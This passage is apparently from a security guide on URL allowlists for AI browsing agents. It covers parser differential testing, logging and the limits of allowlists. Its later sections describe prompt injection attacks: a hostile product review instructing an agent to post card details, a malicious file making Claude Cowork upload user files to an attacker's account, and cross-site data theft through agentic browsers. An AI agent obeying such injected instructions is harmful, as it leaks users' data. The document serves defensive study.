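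| Tool verifies the new certificate | Names in the certificate with `files.example.net` | Match | `r41 hop 1 certificate wrong-name` |

The tool has to send the request number to the proxy when it asks for a tunnel, so that both components use the same one. Without that number, an operator would have to match the logs by time and host, which becomes difficult when an agent has many requests open at once.

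Existing products record some of this information. When Codex's proxy blocks a request, it returns an HTTP 403 error with a code for the reason, such as the host being missing from the allowlist or being on the denylist. Its audit log can record the decision, the reason, the host and the port. OpenAI deliberately leaves out the full URL, path and query, which could contain private data. The log also marks cases in which another component overrode the allowlist, so a reviewer can find them. Docker summarizes allowed and blocked requests by host, which is enough to find a missing allowlist entry but doesn't show which page redirected the agent to that host.

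It is harder to decide how much a refusal should reveal. Claude Code's proxy names the host and reports that it "resolved to a loopback address", which helps a developer whose test site has stopped working. *OpenAgenet* recommends recording only the type of refusal and the request's number, without internal addresses or lookup details, because those would help an attacker map the network. An operator can meet both needs by giving the agent a general reason and keeping the numeric address in a restricted log the agent can't read.

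That address matters most when the proxy refuses a listed public site because its name resolved to an internal machine. The company's own DNS settings may be wrong, or someone may have taken control of the site's DNS records. The operator should find out which before adding an exception.

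## Testing that the components agree

Every safeguard so far depends on code that may contain mistakes, and a customer who buys an agent often can't read that code. But both the developer and the customer can test the agent with addresses that its components might read differently, and compare the host it approves with the host it contacts.

This is differential testing, which *PickleFuzzer* (2026) defines as applying one input to two or more implementations of a protocol or parser. The surveys of URL libraries used it to compare many parsers. An operator needs to compare only the allowlist check and the component that opens the connection, in the versions and settings the agent uses.

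### An acceptance test for one system

The test needs a browser on a machine with no way out except a test proxy. The proxy writes down each host name and port it receives and then refuses the connection, so nothing reaches the internet. The operator also has to clear any list of hosts that skip the proxy. For each test address:

1. Submit the address the way the agent would, as a string in a tool call, together with the address of the current page. The test then includes JSON decoding and the effect of the base URL.
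2. Record whether the check accepts the address, and which host it finds. For this test, the allowlist should permit every valid host. An attacker will pick an address that seems to name a listed host, so the operator needs to know about every disagreement, whatever is on the list today.
3. If the check accepts the address, let the agent continue as it would in production, and record the host, scheme and port the proxy receives.
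4. Compare the two records exactly.

| The check | The browser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Sends nothing | Pass |
| Refuses | Sends a request | Fail: something bypassed the check |
| Accepts host A | Contacts host A | Pass |
| Accepts host A | Sends nothing | No breach, but worth investigating |
| Accepts host A | Contacts host B | Fail, even if both hosts are on the real list |

A check that refused every address would pass this test, so the test report should give the number of addresses accepted as well as the number tested. The operator should also test a sample of the addresses as links, redirects and images, because these may reach the browser by a different route.

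Parsing addresses with a browser's built-in `URL` class is faster than loading pages, so it allows much larger runs. But the class doesn't make the connection, so those runs can only supplement the test with the proxy.

The WHATWG standard's public test data is a good starting set. The documentation for Chromium's copy describes the main file, `urltestdata.json`, as "suitable for any URL parser implementation." Each case has an input, an optional base URL, and either the expected parts or a statement that parsing should fail. A second file, `toascii.json`, covers converting domain names to ASCII, and `setters_tests.json` covers changes to an already parsed URL. You can compare components without the expected results, but when two components disagree, those results show which one departed from the standard.

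### Why passing the standard's tests is not enough

A URL parser that passes all the standard's tests can still disagree with parsers that don't, so a vendor's perfect test results don't settle a question about parser differentials. Ada, the URL parser in Node.js and Cloudflare Workers, passes every test, according to its developers. In 2023, one of them described noticing a big difference in how Ada, Safari, Chrome and Firefox handled URLs, and said that only Ada had passed every test (Nizipli, *URL specification and browser implementation differences*).

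Browsers still fail some of these tests. In an early 2026 run recorded in Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 57120*, Firefox failed 320 of 6,345 tests, Chrome 489 and Safari 6. That is far better than in 2016, when no browser passed much more than two thirds. The counts overstate the problem, since the same address appears in several test files and most of the failures listed for Firefox concern `file:`, `data:` and other addresses that an HTTPS-only allowlist refuses. A few do concern web hosts. Only Firefox failed on a host in an unusual numeric notation, and both Firefox and Chrome failed on a host made of punctuation.

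The run accompanied a change that added tests for numeric hosts, so the first of these failures probably went unnoticed until someone wrote a test for it. A library can therefore follow the standard perfectly and still disagree with the browser it is used with, and a perfect score covers only the cases people thought to test.

### Searching for new disagreements

*dippy_gram* (Kallus and Smith, 2023) describes a fuzzer that looks for such cases automatically. It starts with 200 URLs from WebKit's test suite and runs each through several parsers, recording which paths through the code each parser takes. If the combination of paths is new, the fuzzer compares the results. It reports any difference it finds, and otherwise alters the URL slightly and tries again. This code-coverage feedback steers the search toward behavior that earlier URLs did not trigger.

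Some alterations insert, delete or replace a random byte. Others use the RFC 3986 grammar to replace part of the address with another valid part, so the new address keeps enough structure to get past a parser's first steps. Earlier coverage-guided tools compared only whether each program accepted the input. Kallus and Smith also compared the parts that the parsers returned. An allowlist test needs this comparison because the dangerous addresses are those that both components accept but read differently.

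In *dippy gram*, Kallus, Smith and Utley (2023) tested six Python parsers, including `urllib` and `urllib3`. Several read port numbers with Python's general integer function, which also accepts spaces, underscores and some non-English digits. `urllib3` mistook a scheme containing a dot for the host, while the other five found the host after the slashes. With their fuzzer, they also rediscovered the backslash difference behind the flaw in the Apache authentication module. They report that by late May 2023, developers had patched four bugs in `urllib3`, three in the `rfc3986` library and three in Python's standard library.

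All six parsers accepted a vertical bar in a host, which both URL standards forbid. Comparing the parsers only with each other would not have revealed this. An operator who tests a Python check against a second Python library instead of the browser, because that is easier, can miss a disagreement with the browser in the same way. Kallus and colleagues listed comparisons across programming languages as future work.

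They also had trouble with noise. Preliminary runs with parsers from outside Python, such as curl's, reported too many differences of little use, because these parsers and the Python ones differed in how permissive they were. They let the user choose which differences to ignore, such as capitalization. To remove duplicates, they shortened each reported address to the smallest text that still caused the same difference. An allowlist test can avoid most of the noise by comparing only the scheme, host and port. It shouldn't ignore any further differences in the host, because a rule that treats two spellings as equal could hide a real failure.

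*dippy_gram* is now mainly of historical interest. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) applied differential fuzzing to HTTP servers, and AI has since taken over much of the test writing. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a tool for property-based testing. A developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and the tool generates inputs that might break it. One rule for the URL parser Ada was that if it returns an address unchanged, a reference implementation of the WHATWG standard must accept that address and return it unchanged too. Coding agents wrote the input generators and sorted the results during interactive sessions.

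Keles lists 12 faults in Ada:

| Status | Faults | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | Three in URLPattern, a feature that matches addresses against patterns; outdated Unicode tables; a processor instruction that some machines lack |
| Declined | 1 | Invalid character encoding in query parameters |
| Reported | 6 | Three in URLPattern; two involving length limits when a program changes a host; one in `file:` addresses |

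None of the 12 involves Ada finding the wrong host in an ordinary HTTPS address, which is reassuring about its main parser. But half are in URLPattern, which a developer might well use to match allowlist entries. The outdated tables affected internationalized names. Ada had updated the table that maps characters but not those for normalization and certain other checks, so the library mixed versions of Unicode. An allowlist that accepts only ASCII names avoids this problem.

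Ada's developers closed the declined report as not planned. The difference it describes is in the query, so it can't send a request to the wrong host, but reporting a difference doesn't always get it fixed. If the maintainers decline to fix one that does affect the host, the operator has to refuse addresses that trigger it or choose another parser.

Ada already had its own fuzzer before Keles's work. *Fuzz introspector* (2026), a coverage report from May, shows that one fuzzing program reached 207 of the 614 function calls it could in principle reach. If a vendor says it fuzzes its parser, it is worth asking how much of the code the fuzzer reaches and what it compares the results with.

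These searches are now cheap. In a separate experiment, Keles had agents test five other systems without human guidance, and they found 80 verified bugs for $330, including $195 for triage. An attacker can run the same kind of search on a browsing agent's two parsers for a similar price. Keles warns that a testing agent may improve its score without improving the tests, so someone still has to look at the addresses it generates.

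### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose an operator generates 10,000 random addresses, the check accepts all of them, and the two components never disagree. If the true rate of disagreement among such addresses is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%.

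Fuzzing research also uses this shortcut, the rule of three, and *MC^2* (2022) compares it with a more elaborate bound. The denominator has to be the number of accepted addresses. If the check had refused 9,000 of the 10,000 addresses, the bound for the 1,000 it accepted would be 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%.

A disagreement rate below 0.03% might be acceptable for accidental faults, but an attacker chooses the address and needs only one that works. Suppose two parsers disagree only when three particular characters appear together at one point, and the generator picks each of them at random from the 95 printable ASCII characters. That happens about once in 857,000 addresses, so a run of 10,000 has almost a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who has read both parsers' source code can write such an address on the first attempt, while the operator would need about 2.6 million random tests for a 95%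 chance of finding one.

The bound also applies only to addresses from that generator. If the generator never produces a non-ASCII letter, the result is no evidence that the components agree on internationalized names.

A fuzzer guided by coverage feedback finds more bugs, but its runs can't be used to calculate the bound with simple statistics. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that those statistics require independent tests, and a guided fuzzer chooses each input based on earlier results. An operator who wants both can look for bugs with a guided fuzzer and calculate the bound from a separate, purely random run.

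*STADS* (2018) proposes a different measure, the probability that the next generated input will reveal behavior no earlier input did. In its example, the estimated probability of finding a new path through the program had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. This helps in deciding when more fuzzing is no longer worthwhile, but it too describes only the fuzzer's next input, and an attacker's address doesn't come from the fuzzer.

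### What testing adds to a grammar and a shared parse

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | That two components disagree, with an address as proof | Every address the operator didn't test |
| Restricted grammar | That both URL standards find the same host in every accepted address | Whether the filter and the parsers follow their specifications |
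| Shared parse | That the request uses the approved host, even for malformed addresses | Whether every request goes through it, and what happens at the name lookup |

Testing can't replace the grammar and the shared parse, because only they can cover an unlimited number of addresses, but it can check the assumptions they rest on. In a 2022 discussion of the WHATWG standard, Hunt suggested that a formal grammar would make it possible to prove parts of the parsing procedure equivalent to that grammar. Such a proof wouldn't cover a browser's actual code, which would still need testing.

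A restricted grammar also makes testing more thorough, because there are fewer kinds of address to try. The small grammar described earlier allows about 33 million hosts that consist of one label of up to three characters and a two-letter ending. The Ada library could parse all of them in under ten seconds at the speed its developers measured on a laptop, 188 nanoseconds per URL. Longer names still need random tests, especially near the length limits.

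When the components share one parse of each address, the tests need to check whether any code bypasses it. Unusual routes matter more here than odd spellings, so the most useful tests try to reach an unlisted host through redirects, embedded frames, downloads and background requests.

### What to log in production

The acceptance test compares the approved host with the contacted host, and the same comparison should continue while the agent is working. Each record needs the request number, the approved host, the allowlist entry that matched, the host name the proxy received, the IP address it connected to and the versions of the check and the browser. For example:

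```
r57  approved docs.example.com  contacted docs.example.com   192.0.2.10    match
r58  approved docs.example.com  contacted files.example.net  198.51.100.7  MISMATCH
```

The component that made the connection has to supply the contacted host. If the framework fills in both columns from its own parse, they will always match. For the same reason, the proxy should record the IP address it connected to, and the log should not rely on a later lookup of the name.

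A mismatch should stop the agent and alert someone, even if the second host is on the list. The operator needs the exact address text to reproduce the failure, but that text belongs in a restricted log with a short retention period.

### When to test again

An update to any component that handles the address can create a disagreement, even one the operator didn't choose. In *Update IDNA expectations after bot updates*, Darbinyan (2025) reported that two of WebKit's tests for host names stopped giving their expected results in May 2025, after macOS was updated on the test machines. A year later, De La Toba (2026) reported that a similar test failed constantly on a newer version of macOS. Developers also change browser engines on purpose. In March 2026, van Kesteren, who edits the WHATWG standard, corrected how WebKit handles backslashes in addresses outside the web's own schemes.

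The operator should repeat the acceptance test after an update to:

- the browser, or the tool that controls it
- the URL, HTTP or JSON library, including copies inside other packages
- the operating system, which may supply the resolver and Unicode tables
- the agent framework, gateway or proxy
- the check itself, or the grammar it accepts

Changing an allowlist entry requires a test of the matching function but not of the parsers.

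Every address that has caused a disagreement should stay in the test set permanently, because a later version may bring the disagreement back. Each run should also include newly generated addresses, because agreement on the old ones doesn't show that the components agree on others.

Browser updates often fix serious security flaws, so delaying one for a long test is risky. A short set of test addresses can be run in a few minutes before each update, and a longer search for disagreements can follow it. If the new browser reads an address differently from the allowlist check, it is usually safer to make the check refuse that form of address and install the update anyway.

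### Questions for a vendor

OWASP's *13.1.1 All application components use the same encodings and parsers*, from version 4 of the nonprofit's security verification standard, already asks assessors to verify this point, and names SSRF as one reason. A vendor can answer yes to it in good faith without ever having compared the components. These questions are harder to answer that way:

1. **Which component determines where the request goes, and what does it receive from the check?** The best answer is the approved host itself, or an address built from it. If the check returns only yes or no, the vendor is relying on two parsers to agree.
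2. **Which addresses have you run through both components, and in which versions?** Results for the URL library alone are about conformance. The vendor should be able to show the two hosts side by side.
3. **Which tests did you leave out?** One copy of the standard's test data in Mozilla's source code, which Searchfox displays, carries the label "with failing tests removed." There can be good reasons for this, but an assessor should see the missing cases.
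4. **How many test addresses did the check accept?** Without this number, a result of no disagreements means little.
5. **What did you do about each disagreement?** The vendor should know which reports the library's maintainers fixed, which they declined and which are still open.
6. **Does the test cover redirects, page resources and every other tool with network access?** A vendor may have tested only the navigation tool.
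7. **Can customers see the host and IP address that each request contacted?** If not, they can't investigate a suspected bypass themselves.
8. **What triggers a new test, and can an update reach customers before it finishes?** Automatic browser updates are the likeliest gap.
9. **Will you tell customers if an old version let requests through?** A fix can ship without an advisory, as happened with Claude Code's sandbox.

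An assessor with access to the product should also bring their own test addresses. The vendor has presumably fixed every failure in its own set, so a few addresses it has never seen may reveal more than a long report of passed tests.

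## What a correct address check still lets through

Even if every request goes to a host on the list, an attacker can write on a page the agent reads or misuse whatever the approved sites let visitors do. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a way to confine coding agents during benchmark tests, notes that approving a domain gives access to everything the service behind it can do.

### Harmful instructions on approved pages

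An allowlist entry identifies a site, but much of the site's text may come from people who don't run it, such as reviewers, commenters and advertisers. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed bow tie. One review contains an instruction to reply with the shopper's card details. The agent reads the review and posts the reply on the same site, so it never contacts an unlisted host.

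They call this cross-site prompting, after cross-site scripting, an older attack that puts a malicious script into an otherwise legitimate page. Websites can remove scripts from a comment, but no filter can reliably remove instructions from ordinary prose, because a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions.

Cutting off live access to the web doesn't solve this either. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* documents an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages, and warns that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the answer. Operators should therefore check who can write on a site before adding it to the allowlist. A vendor's documentation is usually safer to allow than its support forum.

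### Data that leaves through an approved site

An agent can also leak data through an approved site if strangers can read what the agent posts there. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can create paths for data exfiltration, and Docker gives the same warning about sites with user-generated content.

An attacker can also receive stolen data privately through an allowed host. InfoQ (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files. A malicious file caused the agent to upload files from the user's workspace to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file-storage service. The service's host was on the allowlist, so the check passed. A list of hosts can't restrict which account a request uses. Anthropic then added a proxy that does this by accepting only the session token issued to that user's virtual machine.

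*Who Grades the Agent?* describes a similar design. A relay adds the model provider's credentials to each request, so the agent never holds a key. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model. It blocks the provider's file storage because one test run could leave files there for another. A proxy that adds credentials should also remove any that the agent supplies, since those could belong to an attacker's account.

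OpenAI advises administrators using Lockdown Mode not to enable actions that change something on a service, even for a trusted app, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor won't see the effect. Actions that only read are less likely to leak data, although they can supply the data that an attacker wants to steal.

Even reading can leak data, because the site's logs record any secret in the path or query of a requested page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how ChatGPT, which has to reach the open web, guards against this:

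1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public URLs.
2. Before the agent loads a URL automatically, the software looks for that exact URL in the index.
3. If the URL is there, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides.

A URL that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. OpenAI chose this check over a list of trusted sites partly because trusted sites can redirect elsewhere, and partly because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The check doesn't establish that a page is trustworthy. It also works better for reading public pages than for working inside an account, since most pages behind a sign-in won't be in a public index.

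### Approved services that contact third parties

Some services send requests on a user's behalf. Model providers, for example, offer web search and code execution that run on the providers' machines. *Who Grades the Agent?* points out that this traffic never passes through the operator's proxy. An operator could allow only the model provider's host and still have an agent that reads the open web.

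A redirect comes back to the agent, so the software can check the new address, but it cannot check a request that an approved service makes to another server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak* (Smalley, 2026) reports research in which approved servers relayed data to unapproved ones.

Before adding a service to the allowlist, the operator should find out whether it contacts addresses its users supply. If it does, the operator can turn that function off, block the requests that trigger it, or apply the service's own domain filter if it has one. Without one of these measures, allowing the service may amount to allowing every host it can reach.

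### Actions misused within an approved site

A browsing agent signed in to a site can usually do whatever the user's account permits. Villa and Tan point out that the same click command might complete a purchase, reply to a review or follow an advertisement, depending on what the site put under the pointer. A host allowlist treats all of these alike. CELLMATE's finer rules can distinguish some of them, but someone has to write those rules for each site.

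OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limiting what a successful deception can achieve. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes believe a lie. The company's payment system caps the refunds regardless of what the worker believes. Detecting deception is harder, because the better attacks look like ordinary correspondence. In OpenAI's tests, a 2025 attack disguised as a routine email about restructuring worked 50% of the time when the user made a particular request.

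For a browsing agent, the equivalent is a separate account with few permissions and a low spending limit. The website enforces both, so they still apply if every component on the operator's side fails.

### Agents that read across sites

Two approved sites can also endanger each other. Browsers normally separate them with the same-origin policy, which prevents one origin's scripts from reading or changing another origin's pages. An agent that reads both pages can carry data between them without a script. Google warns that a compromised agent with access to arbitrary sites can in effect bypass this separation.

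In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how well the separation holds in seven browsers with built-in or added agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built test websites on separate domains, embedded some pages in others, and asked each agent to summarize pages, answer questions and fill in forms. They also told each agent to do whatever the page instructed, as a crude stand-in for a prompt injection.

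| Browser agent | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Types into a page when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
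| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four of the seven browsers met the conditions for one site to steal another's data through the agent. The researchers completed the theft on one of them, Atlas in Agent Mode, in two versions. In the first, a page took content from another site's page embedded in it. In the second, the embedded page took content from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement on an email site might. In the other three of those four browsers, the agent could read and type across sites, but the model refused to follow the page's instructions.

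Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in these browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The agents' refusals are weak reassurance because the researchers did not try sophisticated injections. In the study, some agents also mixed information from different sites in their saved chat history, so a false statement on one site could affect a later answer about another without any injected instruction.

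The tests were manual, used simple pages and are now ten months old, so they don't establish how any of these browsers behaves today. According to the University of Washington, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, and Google, Microsoft and Brave had useful exchanges with the team. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had not shown an end-to-end prompt injection. The objection is fair about what the attack proves, but it doesn't answer the point about the browser's design. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the researchers' project page advises caution.

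*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark study, found that existing agentic browsers frequently violated the policy in ordinary use as well as under attack. The researchers also built an enforcement mechanism into an open-source browser and report that it added little delay.

A domain allowlist permits hosts one at a time and has no rule about what may pass between them. If a webmail site and a public forum are on the same list, the agent can copy an email to the forum. An operator can reduce the danger by giving each task its own short allowlist and its own browser session, with no shared sign-ins or chat history. Hosts added for supporting content need as much scrutiny as the others, because an approved advertising host may supply a malicious page.

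### Why the model should not judge addresses

Even a capable model's judgment of whether an address seems safe can't reliably replace the list. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) tested twelve models with 61,845 disguised URLs that led to known malicious websites. The URLs came with short messages about everyday matters such as parcel tracking or job searches. The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of them, even though their instructions warned of possible attacks.

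These rates are dated. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current ones would probably do better. The rates also reflect a persistent attacker, because when a disguise worked less than 10% of the time on some model, a program rewrote it to be more persuasive. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted none of the parcel-tracking URLs at first and 34% after the rewriting.

The attacker could change only the subdomain, path and query, so the malicious domain remained visible. URLs disguised with appealing descriptions of the site succeeded 71.5% of the time, and those that imitated a well-known site's name succeeded 60.9% of the time. Comparing whole labels would have rejected all of these URLs unless the malicious domain was on the list, because a description in the path doesn't affect the comparison.

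Kong and colleagues also trained a small model to filter URLs. It lowered the acceptance rate by 81 percentage points on average, but still let through 61% of the disguised music links and 70% of the weather links. A filter like this can add protection if it can only refuse addresses that the allowlist has permitted, and can't approve any others. Even an excellent model processes text that the attacker wrote to mislead it, and its output doesn't determine which host the browser will contact.

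### Confining what page content can influence

Two proposals from July 2026 address harm that can happen on an approved page. Both use the nested elements from which a browser builds the page to separate the site's own content from text that others supplied.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees a placeholder, such as "user comment", in place of untrusted text. To learn something about the comment, the agent asks a second, isolated model, which may reply only with a true-or-false value, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An instruction to visit another site doesn't fit any of these formats, so it can't reach the agent.

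The guarantee is that untrusted text can't give the agent new instructions, however an attacker words it. The researchers tested three agents on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, they couldn't complete tasks that required free text from a comment unless a person approved the text first. In a separate test with strengthened injections, no attack succeeded.

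An attacker can still corrupt the isolated model's answers. If the agent asks which of several projects is the right one, a hostile description may persuade the model to name the attacker's project, and the agent then acts on it. Masking also assumes that the site's owner is honest, that the site keeps out hostile scripts, and that every untrusted element is labeled correctly. Labeling by hand took 15 to 30 rules for each of three real sites. A model that inferred the labels from the page structure alone missed 5.8% of the element groups on Booking.com, 8.5% on GitLab and none on Reddit, and the guarantee doesn't cover text in the elements it missed.

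Prismata doesn't need labels from the site's owner. Villa and Tan's system limits both what the agent sees and what it can click, according to the user's task:

1. For each button, link or form field, a model receives only the task, the element and the chain of containers around it. It decides whether the task needs that element. A hostile review elsewhere on the page isn't part of its input.
2. A second process reads the containers from the outside in and fixes each label before it reads further. Anything inside a container marked as user reviews can't receive more trust than the container.
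3. The stricter of the two results applies. Ordinary code then hides what the task doesn't need and refuses any click that the labels don't permit.

An attacker's text can't raise an element's permissions unless the text sits in that element's own chain of containers with no warning sign, such as a "Reviews" heading, before it. Villa and Tan looked for this combination in 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real pages and found it in 94, or about 0.1%. This guarantee limits the attacker's influence, but the model can still assign a wrong label by mistake.

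In tests with three kinds of deceptive pop-up, the attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. On pages without attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks, down from 29.9%. In a 20-task comparison, model costs rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and the time spent on model requests rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds. The system handles text but not images, and it can't stop a fake review from influencing a purchase when the task is to read the reviews.

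The fall to 0.7% is weaker evidence of protection on approved sites than it seems, because the pop-ups tried to send the agent to a malicious website, which a domain allowlist would also have blocked. In a separate test, the attack tried to misuse a feature of the site itself by changing the user's email address. It succeeded once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, which is too few successes to measure an improvement. The survey of real pages is better evidence that the design can work against this kind of attack.

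Neither proposal replaces an allowlist, because both assume the site is honest and the operator still needs a list of which sites to trust. Nikolić and colleagues suggest combining masking with a list of trusted domains and using less certain defenses elsewhere. Either system may not be worth using for an agent that only reads a vendor's documentation, but an agent that handles customer reviews or support tickets would benefit much more.

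### One layer, or the most dependable limit

Docker tells users to treat network policies as "one layer of security, not the only layer." Villa and Tan argue that control by domain is probably too coarse for a web agent. The Cowork upload is the strongest evidence for this view, because the destination check worked as designed and the upload still went through. According to the Washington study, sites that are each acceptable alone can also be unsafe in combination. Neither result shows a correct allowlist letting a request reach an unlisted host.

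The opposing view is that a limit outside the model deserves the most trust. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim of setting "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach." *Silent Egress* (2026) compared several defenses against injections that made an agent send data out. With the two prompt-level defenses combined, 56.7% of attacks still succeeded. With a domain allowlist, the agent still tried to send the data every time, but the software blocked every attempt.

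That test put the attacker's server clearly outside the list, so a working allowlist would almost certainly have blocked it. The result is good evidence that instructions to the model are a poor substitute for a network limit, but the test doesn't measure leaks through listed hosts. *Silent Egress* cautions that attackers who adapt may find other channels. An allowlist's reliability also depends on its implementation. Anthropic reports that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment, the approach on which it has spent the most engineering effort.

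OpenAI's choices for sensitive data support parts of both views. Lockdown Mode restricts outbound requests and, according to OpenAI, disables some features entirely when the company can't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety." This supports relying on hard network limits over the model's judgment. But the setting also turns off agent mode, and OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, because connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features could still expose it.

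The two views concern different risks, so they conflict less than they appear to. The evidence favors an allowlist over any defense that relies on the model for controlling where requests go. But how well an allowlist controls what those requests carry or do depends on the sites it includes. A list of three documentation sites where only the owner can publish gives an attacker few opportunities. If the operator adds a code-hosting site, a webmail service or a wildcard over a shared domain, the allowlist protects much less, even with a perfect parser.
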